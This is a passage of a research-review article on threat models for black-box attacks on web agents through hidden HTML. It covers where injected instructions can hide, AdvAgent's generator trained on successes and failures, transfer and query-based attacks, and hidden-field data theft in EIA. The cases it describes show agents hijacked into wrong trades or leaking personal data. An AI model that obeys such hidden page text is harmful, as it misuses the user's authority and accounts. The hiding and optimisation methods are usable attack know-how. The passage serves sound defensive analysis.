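# Black-Box Attacks on Web Agents Through Website HTML: Writing and Judging the Threat Model

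## How a web agent reads a page, and who writes that page

A web agent uses an AI model to read web pages and to click, type and navigate for a user. Some agents are built into a browser, as in Perplexity's Comet, while others, such as Browser Use, control an ordinary browser from outside. Both kinds often work in accounts the user has already signed in to, so sites treat their clicks as the user's own.

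Every web agent has a backend model and a harness. The backend model chooses the agent's actions and is either a language model or a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The harness is ordinary code that prepares each page for the model and carries out the actions it chooses. Companies often sell access to their models but keep the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, private, so an attacker cannot look inside the backend model. The attacker may still be able to change a web page before the model reads it, and that can be enough to change what the agent does. Security researchers call an attack made without access to the model's internals a black-box attack.

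A threat model lists the attackers a system has to withstand and what each can do. For a web agent, it has to start with how page content reaches the model and who writes that content.

### One turn of the loop

Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the company's guide for developers who connect its Claude models to a browser, describes a typical loop. The developer's application sends Claude the user's request, and Claude returns the names of one or more operations, such as opening an address and then reading the page. The application performs them in its own browser and sends back the results, including a text list in which every element has a reference such as ref_2. Claude can then return a click on ref_2, which the application performs. The loop continues until Claude returns plain text instead of another operation. Claude has no direct access to the browser, so it gets all its information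 about the page from the application.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *AdvAgent*, a study of black-box attacks on such agents, write one turn of the loop as a formula:

a = Π({i, h}, T, A)

Here Π is the backend model, i is a screenshot of the page, h is the page's HTML, T is the user's task, and A is the list of actions the agent has already taken. The output a is the next action, which consists of an operation o, its argument r, and a target element e. For example, on a trading site, the agent types (o) "Microsoft" (r) into the stock box (e).

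The task T comes from the user, but i and h both come from the page, with i = I(h), where I is the browser's rendering of the HTML into a picture. Someone who can edit h can therefore change both inputs, or change only what the model reads in h and leave the picture the same. Their edits can also affect the record A indirectly, because a wrong action on one turn is part of the record on the next.

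Real agents differ from the formula because the harness usually shortens h before passing it to the model, and text that the harness drops cannot influence the model. Anthropic, for example, tells developers to cap accessibility-tree readings at 50,000 characters. Some agents also differ by choosing a single action in more than one step, as the two-stage agent SeeAct does. Anyone judging a threat model should therefore ask to see the exact text and images sent to the model, because the page's source code alone doesn't show what the model reads.

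### Three views of one page

In *Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's guidance for site developers, Kulikowski and More list three ways an agent can read a page: a screenshot, the HTML, and the accessibility tree. Each can contain things that a person looking at the page would miss, though the reasons differ.

A screenshot contains only pixels, so it can show the model tiny or faint text but not code comments or labels that the browser does not draw. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI models and checked for concealment methods including near-zero font sizes and low contrast. A defender has to test whether a particular model can read tiny or faint text in a particular screenshot. Sometimes nobody is watching the page. ChatGPT's cloud browser, for example, runs remotely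 and can continue a task in the background, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

Text taken from the page's code gives an attacker more places to insert text. A browser turns HTML into the DOM, a tree of page elements that scripts can keep changing after the page has loaded. Depending on what it filters out, a harness that copies this tree into text may include comments, elements hidden by styling, and attributes, which are named values inside an element's tag.

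The accessibility tree is a condensed description of the page that the browser derives from the DOM for screen readers and other assistive software. It gives each element's role (button, link, text box), name and state. A developer can set the name with an attribute called aria-label, which the browser does not display. A button that shows only a magnifying glass can thus be named "Search" for blind users, but the attribute can hold any other text as well. As Iqbal (2026) points out in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, the tree omits hidden form fields, although the browser submits them with the rest of the form.

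Khodayari and colleagues found that about 70% of the injected instructions they confirmed were in parts of a page that browsers do not render, such as comments, metadata and headers. That figure overstates what a browser agent would encounter, because a large share of those instructions were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but which are not part of the DOM or the screenshot. A crawler that reads the raw response could see them, but an agent that reads the accessibility tree normally would not.

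The form in which a model receives a page also affects how often it follows injected instructions. In 5,200 trials, Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing such instructions, and varied the form of the page. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models given plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the form preserved the page's structure. Summarising is a milder task than buying shares, and the study measured instructions already circulating on the web, so a determined attacker could do better. Still, the comparison gives some reason to think that a harness that reduces a page to plain text also removes cues that help the model.

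### What current products read, and what vendors ask of websites

Commercial agents mostly combine the views because each one can leave out information. Kulikowski and More explain that the code may contain a generic box that styling and scripts have turned into a button, while a screenshot shows where the button is but not what it does. Anthropic gives Claude separate operations for reading the accessibility tree, reading the visible text and taking a screenshot. It recommends reading the tree first, because that often costs less than an image, and using screenshots for content that the tree describes poorly. By default, the tree operation returns only visible elements, but a visible element can still have a name that doesn't appear on screen, and the developer's own code decides which elements count as visible.

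OpenAI's current developer documentation describes two ways for an agent to read a page. In one, the agent works from screenshots and uses mouse and keyboard actions. In the other, the application returns page text and a list of elements with their roles and labels. OpenAI's finished products differ too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes an agent that views pages through screenshots, whereas OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* mentions both page text and screenshots as material that can enter the model's context. A threat model that assumes the agent sees only screenshots may therefore hold for one OpenAI product and fail for another.

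Vendors have also asked site owners to add markup that helps agents read their pages. Kulikowski and More advise developers to use standard buttons and links, give custom controls an explicit role, and tie each label to its field. Chrome for Developers' *A developer toolkit to make your website agent-ready* describes the accessibility tree as the primary data model of agents and presents an automated audit that checks whether every interactive element has a name. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* similarly advised site owners to add descriptive roles, labels and states so that the agent in its Atlas browser could understand their pages. OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas and replaced that page with a notice, *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, which does not contain the advice.

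Good accessibility labels help disabled users, but agents also read them, and most sighted users never see them. Deleting them would hurt screen-reader users and probably make the agent less accurate, so a defender has the harder job of controlling who can write them.

### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that a model reads while doing someone else's task. The attack is indirect because the user's own agent fetches the text and the attacker never addresses the model. Greshake and colleagues first described the attack in 2023.

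The weakness comes from how a language model takes input. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page text as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The developer can mark where the page text begins, and the model's maker can train the model to give that text less authority. But the same network still processes every token, and no separate mechanism prevents the model from treating a sentence on the page as an instruction.

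Websites already defend against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets their own code to run inside another party's page, by removing executable markup from untrusted input. An injected instruction needs no markup. As Iqbal explains, plain text passes that filter, and an agent that reads it may then do, with the user's authority, what the filter would have stopped a script from doing. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it has real authority and is tricked into using it by someone who has none.

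Vendors do not claim to have fixed indirect prompt injection. Anthropic has trained Claude to resist injected instructions and runs classifiers over what the browser returns, but it still tells developers that Claude "sometimes follows instructions found in page content." OpenAI warns in its developer documentation that page content can influence the model. Google's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to browsers with agents. A threat model should therefore assume that the agent may obey hostile text and describe what happens when it does.

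### An order page with several authors

The text on a web page seldom comes from a single source. Iqbal cites measurements in which third parties, meaning anyone other than the site's operator, appear on 92% of pages. The median site among the thousand most popular has 66 of them. Third parties also load other third parties, so about half of websites display content they did not load themselves.

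Take a user who tells an agent to buy one share of Microsoft on a brokerage site. The brokerage's developers wrote the order form and the button that submits it. The box for the company's name, which suggests matches as the user types, comes from a package: ready-made software that the developers installed and now serve as part of their own code. An analytics script, which counts visits and clicks, loads from another company's server each time the page opens. An advertising network fills a strip beside the form. A harness that lists the interactive elements might pass the model something like this:

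```
combobox "Company or ticker" [ref_1]
textbox "Number of shares" [ref_2]
button "Review order" [ref_3]
link "Compare savings accounts" [ref_4]
```

The first line comes from the package, the next two from the brokerage and the last from an advertiser, but the list doesn't show who wrote each one. The analytics script isn't listed, though it could rewrite any of the other lines. The browser does track which server each document came from, and it stops code from one site reading the content of another. Iqbal criticizes agents for discarding this information when they flatten a page into one text or one image.

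Some products keep part of it. Parker describes a design for Chrome in which the model does not receive frames (documents embedded from other servers) unrelated to the task, including adverts. That would remove the fourth line if the advert were in its own frame. It would not remove text that a third-party script writes directly into the order page, because the browser treats that text as the site's own.

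Normally, the agent types "Microsoft" into the first box and "1" into the second, then reviews and places the order. The attack that Xu and colleagues study changes only the argument, not the operation or the target box, so that the agent buys a share in a different company.

### What a threat model has to state

A usable threat model specifies what the attacker knows, can write, wants and must avoid, and whom the defender trusts. Iqbal, for instance, trusts the user, the browser, the harness and the site's operator, but not the judgement of the backend model.

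Attackers differ widely in how much they know about the agent and its task. An advertiser may not know which agent will visit the brokerage, which view of the page its harness uses, or which share the user wants. Someone who can run the same agent on a copy of the order page can try different wordings until one works, without seeing the model's weights.

How much of the page an attacker can write varies just as much. The advertiser supplies a few words and a link, whereas a dishonest developer at the brokerage can change any part of the page. Xu and colleagues let their attacker modify the page's HTML. Iqbal's attacker controls only some third-party content, or code inside its own frame, and Iqbal explicitly excludes anyone who controls the site itself. A good result against Iqbal's attacker therefore doesn't show that an agent is safe from the dishonest developer.

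The attacker might want a different share, a larger order, the user's account details, or a failed purchase. Iqbal leaves the failed purchase out of scope and counts only attacks that need the agent, reasoning that an attacker who can reach the goal with their own scripts has no use for one. This condition may exclude even changes to the order, since code from a malicious package running inside the form might be able to make them by itself, whoever filled in the form.

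The attacker must avoid different things depending on who or what is checking. The brokerage may review changes to its code, and a classifier may scan the page before the model acts on it. The user may be watching, or may at least see a final request for approval. Parker writes that Chrome's agent will try to pause for permission before it completes a purchase. An edit that leaves the page looking unchanged gets past a user who only glances at it, but a user who reads an accurate confirmation can still catch the attack by noticing the wrong company's name.

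## Set out what the attacker knows and can query

Keeping a model's weights private hides only part of what an attacker would like to know about a web agent. Other parts are public, for sale or easy to guess. Researchers also use "black-box" for attackers with quite different access, so anyone writing a threat model has to address each kind of knowledge and access separately.

### What a proprietary backend hides

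| What the attacker wants | Usual position | Ways to get it, or get close |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Hidden | Use an open model as a stand-in |
| Output probabilities | Depends on the provider | Request them, if the provider's interface offers them |
| System prompt and page format | Hidden in closed products, public in open-source harnesses | Read the code, or record the traffic of an agent on one's own machine |
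| The agent's behaviour on a given page | For sale | Open an account and run the agent |
| The page itself | Open to any visitor or customer | Save a copy |
| The user's task and history | Hidden | Guess from the purpose of the page |

Gradients show how a small change to the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output, so an attacker who has them can follow them towards a working attack instead of guessing. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attacker against agents that ran on open models. The attacker could change only one image of roughly 300 by 300 pixels, such as an advert, but the research agent SeeAct still chose both the attacker's action and the exact page element for it in 70% to 97% of tasks, depending on the backend. The paper notes that the need for gradients limits the method against closed models. If an agent runs on an open model, its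 threat model has to include this attacker, and results from black-box tests don't cover it.

The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, is less protected than the weights. In *MUZZLE* (2026), Syros, Rose and colleagues assume an attacker who runs the agent locally and uses a proxy to read the messages between the agent and the model. They argue that this works for both proprietary and open-source agents. That is plausible when the agent assembles its prompt on the user's computer, but a customer can probably record much less when the vendor's servers assemble the prompt or run the browser.

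The attacker normally can't read the user's request but can infer part of it from the page. If a user's agent opens a brokerage's order form, the user probably wants to place an order, but the attacker can't tell from the form that the order is for Microsoft shares.

### Three grades of black-box access

A blind attacker cannot run the target agent or see what it does. An attacker with a copy can run the same agent, or a close match, on their own pages and try again after each failure. An attacker with live feedback finds out what deployed agents do when real users send them to the altered page.

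The quality of the attacker's copy of the agent depends on the product. An attacker who installs the open-source Browser Use and pays for the same backend model has a nearly exact copy. For a closed product, the attacker can subscribe and point the agent at a replica of the order page. This copy still lacks the victim's history and saved preferences, and the vendor may change the model or its filters between the attacker's tests and the attack.

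The value of live feedback depends on what the attacker can observe. *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes AutoInject, an attack generator that learns from whether the agent carried out the injected action and whether it also completed the user's own task. An attacker can use the first signal wherever they can detect the injected action. The second is realistic mainly for someone who controls the test environment or makes the model. On the order page, an advertiser might see a click on the advert but not which share the agent bought, whereas a dishonest developer at the brokerage could read the order.

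Live feedback reflects real users' settings better than tests on a copy, but the attacker has to wait for agents to arrive, and each failed attempt may alert somebody.

### AdvAgent's threat model

Xu and colleagues released the attack behind the brokerage example in 2024 as *AdvWeb* and published it in 2025 as *AdvAgent*. In their threat model, the attacker has no access to the agent's framework, the backend model's weights, or its logits (the raw scores from which a model computes output probabilities). The attacker can only read the page's HTML, h, and change it to an adversarial version, h_adv.

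The attacker wants to turn the action (o, r, e) into (o, r_adv, e), so that the agent types "NVIDIA" instead of "Microsoft". Xu and colleagues add two constraints. The first concerns what the user can see:

I(h) = I(h_adv)

The altered page must look the same as the original. Xu and colleagues meet this requirement by putting their text only in attributes that the page doesn't display, such as aria-label. The requirement applies only to the page before the agent acts. Once the agent types the wrong name, that name is visible in the box.

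The second constraint lets the attacker change targets cheaply:

h'_adv = D(h_adv, r_adv, r'_adv)

D is a fixed function that replaces one target with another in a working attack page. Xu and colleagues use the simplest version, a search and replace. For example, D(h_adv, "NVIDIA", "Apple") turns an attack that makes the agent buy NVIDIA into one that makes it buy Apple, without further trials.

### Training on successes and failures

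Xu and colleagues use a four-step procedure to train a language model that writes the hidden text.

1. GPT-4 writes ten varied candidate texts for each training task. Each has a placeholder where the attacker's target will go.
2. The researchers insert each candidate into the page, run the agent, and sort the candidates into successes and failures.
3. They train a small open model, Mistral-7B, to reproduce the successful candidates.
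4. They train it further on pairs of candidates, one successful and one failed, so that it learns to prefer the kind that works.

Step 3 is ordinary supervised training. If q⁺ is a successful text and π_θ(q⁺ | h) is the probability that the generator, with weights θ, writes it when given page h, training minimises

L_SFT = −E_h Σᵢ log π_θ(qᵢ⁺ | h)

The loss falls as the successful texts become more probable. It doesn't use the failed texts, which are also informative because very small differences can decide whether a text succeeds. In one pair that Xu and colleagues show, changing a single pronoun turned a failed text into a successful one.

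Step 4 uses the failures, written q⁻, through a method called direct preference optimization (DPO):

L_DPO = −E_h Σᵢ,ⱼ log σ( β log [π_θ(qᵢ⁺ | h) / π_ref(qᵢ⁺ | h)] − β log [π_θ(qⱼ⁻ | h) / π_ref(qⱼ⁻ | h)] )

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the generator taken after step 3. Each fraction compares how probable a text is now with how probable it was then. If training has raised the probability of the successful text more than that of the failed one, the difference inside the outer brackets is positive. The function σ converts that difference into a number between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when the number is close to 1. At the start both fractions equal 1, so the difference is 0, σ gives 0.5, and each pair contributes a loss of about 0.69. The constant β controls how far the generator may drift from the frozen copy.

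The attacker computes all the gradients in this procedure on their own generator. The only information they use from the agent is its visible action, which they mark as a success or a failure. They can therefore use gradient-based training to attack a model whose gradients are hidden.

### What AdvAgent achieved

Xu and colleagues chose 440 tasks in finance, medicine, housing and cooking from Mind2Web, a dataset of recorded tasks on real websites. They used 240 for training and 200 for testing. With ten candidates for each training task, the attacker needs about 2,400 trials. They attacked SeeAct, an agent that first describes its next action from a screenshot and then uses the HTML to find the right element. The results below are attack success rates (ASR), here the share of trials in which the agent's action at a single step exactly matched the one the attacker wanted.

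| What Xu and colleagues tested | Backend | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | GPT-4V | 97.5% |
| Full method | Gemini 1.5 | 99.8% |
| Without preference training | GPT-4V | 69.5% |
| Successful texts, with a new target | GPT-4V | 98.5% |
| Successful texts, in a different attribute | GPT-4V | 97.0% |
| Successful texts, in a different position | GPT-4V | 71.0% |
| Texts that worked on GPT-4V, moved to another backend | Gemini 1.5 | 18.0% |
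| Gradient attack developed on an open model | Both | 0% |
| Full method against three prompt defences | Gemini 1.5 | 88.8% to 89.8% |

The three rows about successful texts start from attacks that had already worked, so they measure how often those attacks still work after a change, not how often the whole method succeeds. Preference training made the largest difference in cooking, where it raised the rate from 49.2% to 98.0%.

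The 0% result is weaker evidence than it looks. The gradient attack, GCG, searches for a string of tokens that makes a chatbot begin its reply in a chosen way. Xu and colleagues developed the strings on the open model LLaVA-NeXT and then used them against SeeAct. Three other attacks also scored 0%. All four may have failed because the attacker lacked access to the backend, or because they were designed for chatbots.

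The defence results apply only to Gemini 1.5. The two backends, GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5, date from 2023 and 2024. The rates show that the method worked very well against the models of that time, but a threat model should not use them as estimates for an agent running on a 2026 model.

### Whether "black-box" is the right label

AdvAgent is black-box in that the attacker never sees weights, gradients or output probabilities. But the method needs two things that readers of the threat model could easily miss.

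The attacker needs feedback from the victim agent to train the generator. An attacker who could only edit HTML could not collect 2,400 labelled trials. Xu and colleagues list among their limitations that they need the agent's responses before they can optimise the attack, and they gather these responses offline. SeeAct's code is public, so anyone with a paid account for the backend can do the same. After training, the generator can write a text for a new page without further queries. A threat model should therefore state separately what the attacker can query during preparation and during the attack.

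The method also relies on knowing the agent's current step, because Xu and colleagues insert their text at the element that the dataset records as the correct one for the agent's next action. When they moved successful texts from just after that element to just before it, the average success rate fell to 71.0%. It fell to 26.0% in finance but stayed at 82% or higher in the other three domains. The finance result matters most for the brokerage, and it suggests that a small mistake about position can make many attacks fail.

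How much an attacker must know to position the injected text correctly depends on the page. Every agent that orders a share has to fill in the stock box, so the attacker can prepare that element in advance. The attacker doesn't need to know that the user asked for Microsoft, because the injected text only has to name the company to buy instead. On a news site with hundreds of links, the element the agent will act on next is much harder to predict. Liao and colleagues, whose attack EIA targets personal details, assume that the attacker doesn't know the user's task.

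An accurate description of AdvAgent's attacker is "black-box, with query access to a copy and knowledge of the task step". Its 97.5% success rate should not be treated as the risk from blind attackers. Any defender who assumes that an attacker cannot obtain a copy should explain what would prevent it.

### Attacks developed on another model

A blind attacker can develop a text on one agent and use it unchanged on another, which is called a transfer attack. When Xu and colleagues moved 25 successful texts in each domain from GPT-4V to Gemini 1.5, most failed. None worked in finance, one worked in housing, two in cooking and 15 in medicine. With feedback from Gemini 1.5 itself, the same method reached a 99.8% success rate.

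Gradients from an open model don't seem to help much with newer targets either. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that attacks optimised with full access to open models did not transfer to frontier models, the most capable commercial ones. It also found that GCG's gradients gave little advantage over a random signal. It concludes that the meaning and structure of an injected text matter more than the exact tokens.

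Texts that defeat a strong model transfer to other models much better than texts that defeat a weak one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses attacks from a large public competition. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on other models at rates between 44% and 81%. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an example from the most vulnerable group of models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry. Injections that hijacked a web agent running on GPT-5 also hijacked agents on other models in 82.5% of cases on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

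The competition's analysts suggest that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits weaknesses that many models share. Such attacks may also transfer partly because a vulnerable target falls for more attacks of every kind. In either case, keeping the backend's name secret gives little protection, because an attacker who can buy access to the most robust agent doesn't have to know which one the user runs. Choosing a robust backend does protect against attack texts developed on weaker ones.

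An attacker who cannot query the target can sometimes succeed by preparing the attack on an agent with the same defence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested selected pages with malicious pop-ups, optimised against the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, on two larger models. The pages compromised the agents in 83.9% to 94.7% of cases, averaged over several defences. All three models are small by commercial standards, and the pop-ups are visible, so the result is only weak evidence of how well hidden text would work on a frontier model.

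The harness can also make an attack hard to transfer. *QueryIPI* (2025), which studies coding agents, reports an average success rate of 26% across three closed backends. The success rate of one attack on a simulated Copilot fell from 85% to almost zero when the researchers changed only the backend. They attribute this to Copilot's prompt, which put all its tool descriptions on a single line. The attack had become tuned to how one model processed that unusual format.

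An attacker can also reuse the method for writing an attack text instead of a finished text. *Genesis* (2025) builds a library of strategies from 240 training tasks on one model and applies it to another, writing new text for each case. Success rates stayed high in nearly every combination of models and well above the same system's rates without a library. A blind attacker with a good library is probably more dangerous than the 18.0% success rate of AdvAgent's fixed texts suggests.

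### Feedback against newer models

Researchers have since tested attacks with feedback on full websites. Syros and colleagues criticise AdvAgent for working on frozen copies of pages, and built MUZZLE to attack agents on working sites in a closed test network. MUZZLE monitors the agent during a harmless task and ranks the places on the page where an ordinary user could add text, such as a comment. It puts a placeholder in the top-ranked place and records where the placeholder appears in the prompt. Before running the whole agent, it tests candidate texts at that position in the prompt by sending single requests to the backend model.

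When an attempt fails, MUZZLE checks whether the text reached the model. If it did not, MUZZLE tries another place on the page, and if it did, MUZZLE rewrites the text. An attacker without access to the model's traffic could not easily tell these failures apart. MUZZLE's attacker therefore sees more of what the agent does than AdvAgent's attacker does, but has less power over the page.

The agent adopted the attacker's goal in about four-fifths of 55 runs with Browser Use and GPT-4o, and completed it in about a third. Across all the models and harnesses tested, Syros and colleagues found a total of 44 attacks that ran to completion. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B, which are also behind the current frontier.

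Vendors have built stronger attackers to find weaknesses in their own systems, a practice called red-teaming. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Before settling on an attack, the model can send a candidate to a simulator that shows how the browser agent would reason and act, then revise the candidate and try again. OpenAI says that this system found strategies missing from its human red-teaming and from outside reports, and that OpenAI trained a new version of the agent in response. The post gives no success rate.

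*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how queries help an attacker. On scenarios from an earlier prompt injection competition, GPT-5.5 roughly matched human red-teamers when asked to write a single attack, and did better when it could query the target. The GPT-Red system, which OpenAI had trained to work with such queries, succeeded in far more scenarios than GPT-5.5 or the humans. In a separate experiment with an untrained attacker, revising one attack over successive queries worked better than using the same number of queries on independent attempts.

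Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's access as black-box and limit the number of queries. Yet GPT-Red typically gets the user's latest message, often the log probabilities of the agent's output tokens, and sometimes the agent's full record of a run. Few outside attackers would have all of this. However, GPT-Red is allowed to change only a single tool response or a few unimportant files, so its results don't necessarily apply to a developer who can rewrite every page of a site.

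OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which it called its most robust model against prompt injection. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) then attacked two models of that family, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. Their attacker can query the target but cannot see its weights or logits. The first attempts applied two existing training methods directly to these targets, and both ended with a success rate of 0%.

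The reason lies in how such training works. The generator writes a group of K candidates and learns by comparing those that succeed with those that fail, so it learns nothing from a group in which all have the same result. If each candidate succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group contains both is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

If each of ten candidates succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of at least one success is about 97% for s = 0.3, about 1% for s = 0.001, and zero for s = 0. AdvAgent's procedure would presumably also stop at s = 0, because it would have no successes to train on.

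Yin and colleagues got around this by training the generator against a sequence of increasingly difficult targets, moving to the next only when the generator could occasionally succeed against it. They trained a small open model against GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra. Ordering the targets by difficulty was not enough on its own. The generator almost never beat Luna when they began with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano, and it almost never beat Terra when they left out Luna.

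| Target | One text per case | Best of ten texts per case | Best of ten, shopping tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% | 31.7% |

The two main columns roughly correspond to different attackers. Someone with a copy of the agent can test ten texts and publish the one that works, so the best-of-ten figure is closer to their chances. The single-text figure is closer for a blind attacker who can place only one text, and only if the generator suits the target. Yin and colleagues tested the generator trained on Terra against GPT-6-Luna, which it had never attacked, and it succeeded in 47.3% of cases with ten texts each. Against Muse-Spark-1.2, further training with feedback from that model raised its success rate from 35.5% to 82.3%, a large gain from target feedback like the one seen with AdvAgent.

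These tests used AgentDyn, a set of tasks for agents that call software tools, rather than a browser reading hidden attributes, so they don't give a rate for the brokerage. They are still evidence against assuming that a 2026 model makes query access harmless, particularly since the attacker needs only paid access to several models.

### What provider interfaces can reveal

An attacker who sees only success or failure has no guidance while every attempt fails, but output probabilities would provide it. Suppose a new candidate text raises the chance that the agent types "NVIDIA" from one in a million to one in a thousand. The agent still types "Microsoft" in almost every trial, so a record of its actions shows no difference. The probabilities would show the thousandfold improvement, and the attacker could build on it.

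Some model interfaces can return probabilities for the tokens that the model generates. An attacker learns less from an interface that gives the probability of only the chosen token than from one that also lists the most likely alternatives. A user of a finished web agent may see no probabilities at all, even when developers can request them from the same backend.

Fine-tuning services, which let customers train a private version of a model on their own examples, can open a second route. Such a service may report a loss, which measures how improbable the customer's examples are under the model. If an example pairs a page with the action "type NVIDIA", its loss reveals roughly what the output probability would. This works only if the service reports the loss precisely enough and its model resembles the one in the web agent.

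Reasoning traces may also leak useful information to an attacker, because they can show why an attack failed. OpenAI says it does not disclose its agent's full traces to outside users, and it counts its own access to them as an advantage over outside attackers.

Providers can open or close any of these routes without changing the model, so an old demonstration does not show whether one works today. The agent builder should check the current documentation for the exact model and account type, send a test request for probabilities, and find out what a fine-tuning job reports. The threat model should date these checks. If either probabilities or a usable loss is available, the threat model should describe an attacker who can measure how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. Tests that report only success or failure will underestimate that attacker.

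## Set out what hidden HTML can tell the agent

A web page can contain much more text than it displays, so an attacker who can edit one has many places to put an instruction where nobody viewing the page will see it. Most of those places are useless against any particular agent, because the harness that processes the page never passes their contents to the backend model.

*Not an A11y* (2026), a study of AI agents on Android phones, records where the attacker put the text in each attack and which input carried it to the agent. In one attack, an app shows the user harmless content and exposes an instruction only through the accessibility tree. A threat model for a web agent should record the same two facts separately.

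### Which views pass on which text

The table gives the usual result for the main hiding places. "Stripped text" means the words left after a program deletes the HTML tags without working out how the page would look. Structured data is a block of machine-readable facts, such as a product's price, that sites include for search engines.

| Where the text is | Screenshot | Full HTML | Stripped text | Accessibility tree |
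|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility label (aria-label) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alternative text of an image | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Comment in the code | No | Yes | No | No |
| Metadata, such as a page description | No | Yes | No | No |
| Structured data | No | Yes | Only if the program keeps scripts | No |
| Element styled not to display | No | Yes | Yes | Usually no |
| Fully transparent element | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
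| Element positioned off screen | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text in the background colour, or underneath another element | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A harness can change most of these results. It may delete comments and scripts from the HTML to save space, or keep only the elements currently in view, which removes text positioned off screen. If it limits the length of its input, text near the end of a long page may not fit.

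Some hidden text gets into the accessibility tree in less obvious ways. Browsers leave undisplayed elements out of the tree, but a developer can name such an element as the source of a button's label or description, and the browser then copies its text into the tree. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes page snapshots that include each element's description as well as its role and label, so they could carry that text to the model. Browsers also use the page title, which is part of the metadata, as the name of the whole page in the tree. An example tree in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), taken from a forum, starts with the title of a post.

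Attackers can also hide text inside other text by using Unicode characters that have no visible shape. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for text hidden this way. These characters can go wherever the surrounding text goes, including into a label, unless the harness removes them.

A developer can hide an element from assistive software while leaving it visible on the screen. An agent that uses only the accessibility tree would then miss text that a customer can read, such as a warning beside the brokerage's order button.

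### Testing what gets through

Which hidden text reaches an agent depends on the harness, as a small test from September 2026 shows. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI readers, five of them concealed. Saxton's text extractor dropped the HTML comment and the image's alternative text, but passed on the undisplayed block, the white text on a white background, the one-pixel element and the visible note.

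An agent reading the accessibility tree would probably have received different text. The tree would include the alternative text but omit the undisplayed block and the one-pixel element, which Saxton had marked as hidden from screen readers. Saxton's agents recognised all four instructions that reached them and carried out none. This was one person's system tested on one page, so the result is better evidence about text extraction than about how well models resist hidden instructions.

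Some harnesses are much more selective. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* compares agents that receive only a screenshot with agents that also receive a numbered list of interactive elements, each with its role and label. Hidden text can reach the second kind of agent only if it is in the label of something the agent can click or fill in, so a comment or a transparent paragraph would not reach it.

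Few builders can rely on screenshots alone to keep hidden text out. In *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025) found that agents most commonly read a page by extracting content from the DOM. *Mind the Web* (2025) notes that agents that combine views of a page are more capable but also give attackers more channels. A hidden instruction can reach the agent through any one of them.

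Hidden text that reaches the model may still have no effect. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, gave two open models the full HTML of about 140 altered pages, along with the visible text, and asked for summaries. Each page hid an injection in one of eight places, chosen at random. The injection changed the summary in 29% of cases for Llama 4 Scout and 16% for Gemma 9B IT. All the successes came from metadata, comments, transparent elements and, in two cases, hidden scripts. Injections in accessibility labels and alternative text never succeeded, even though the models received them.

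The study is small and its page counts don't quite agree, so it is weak evidence for ranking hiding places. It also doesn't show that labels are safe. An agent filling in a form needs a text box's label to choose the right box, whereas a model writing a summary has little use for it. AdvAgent's hidden text worked very well in that attribute.

In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) also show that text in a page's HTML can reach an agent through the accessibility tree and change what it does. Their attacks made an agent click adverts and give away login details. But they used the gradients of an open model, Llama-3.1, to write the text, so their success rates don't apply to a black-box attacker.

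A compliance rate can also be low because the models failed to produce usable answers. When Khodayari and colleagues compared different forms of the same pages, this happened for 20.3% of the HTML inputs, because many pages were too long for the models. Structured snapshots of the rendered page allow a fairer comparison with plain text, since only 3.5% of them led to errors. The models still complied less often when given snapshots (1.1%) than when given plain text (3.9%).

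### The Environmental Injection Attack

*EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Environmental Injection Attack (EIA), which adds a hidden field to a genuine page and gets the agent to type the user's personal data into it. The attacker can edit the page but knows neither the user's task T nor the list A of actions the agent has already taken, and can only infer from the page what data it is likely to require. The attack must also leave the agent able to finish its task, because a user whose task fails may investigate.

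In the notation used for AdvAgent, the altered page is

h_adv = E(h, p, α, β)

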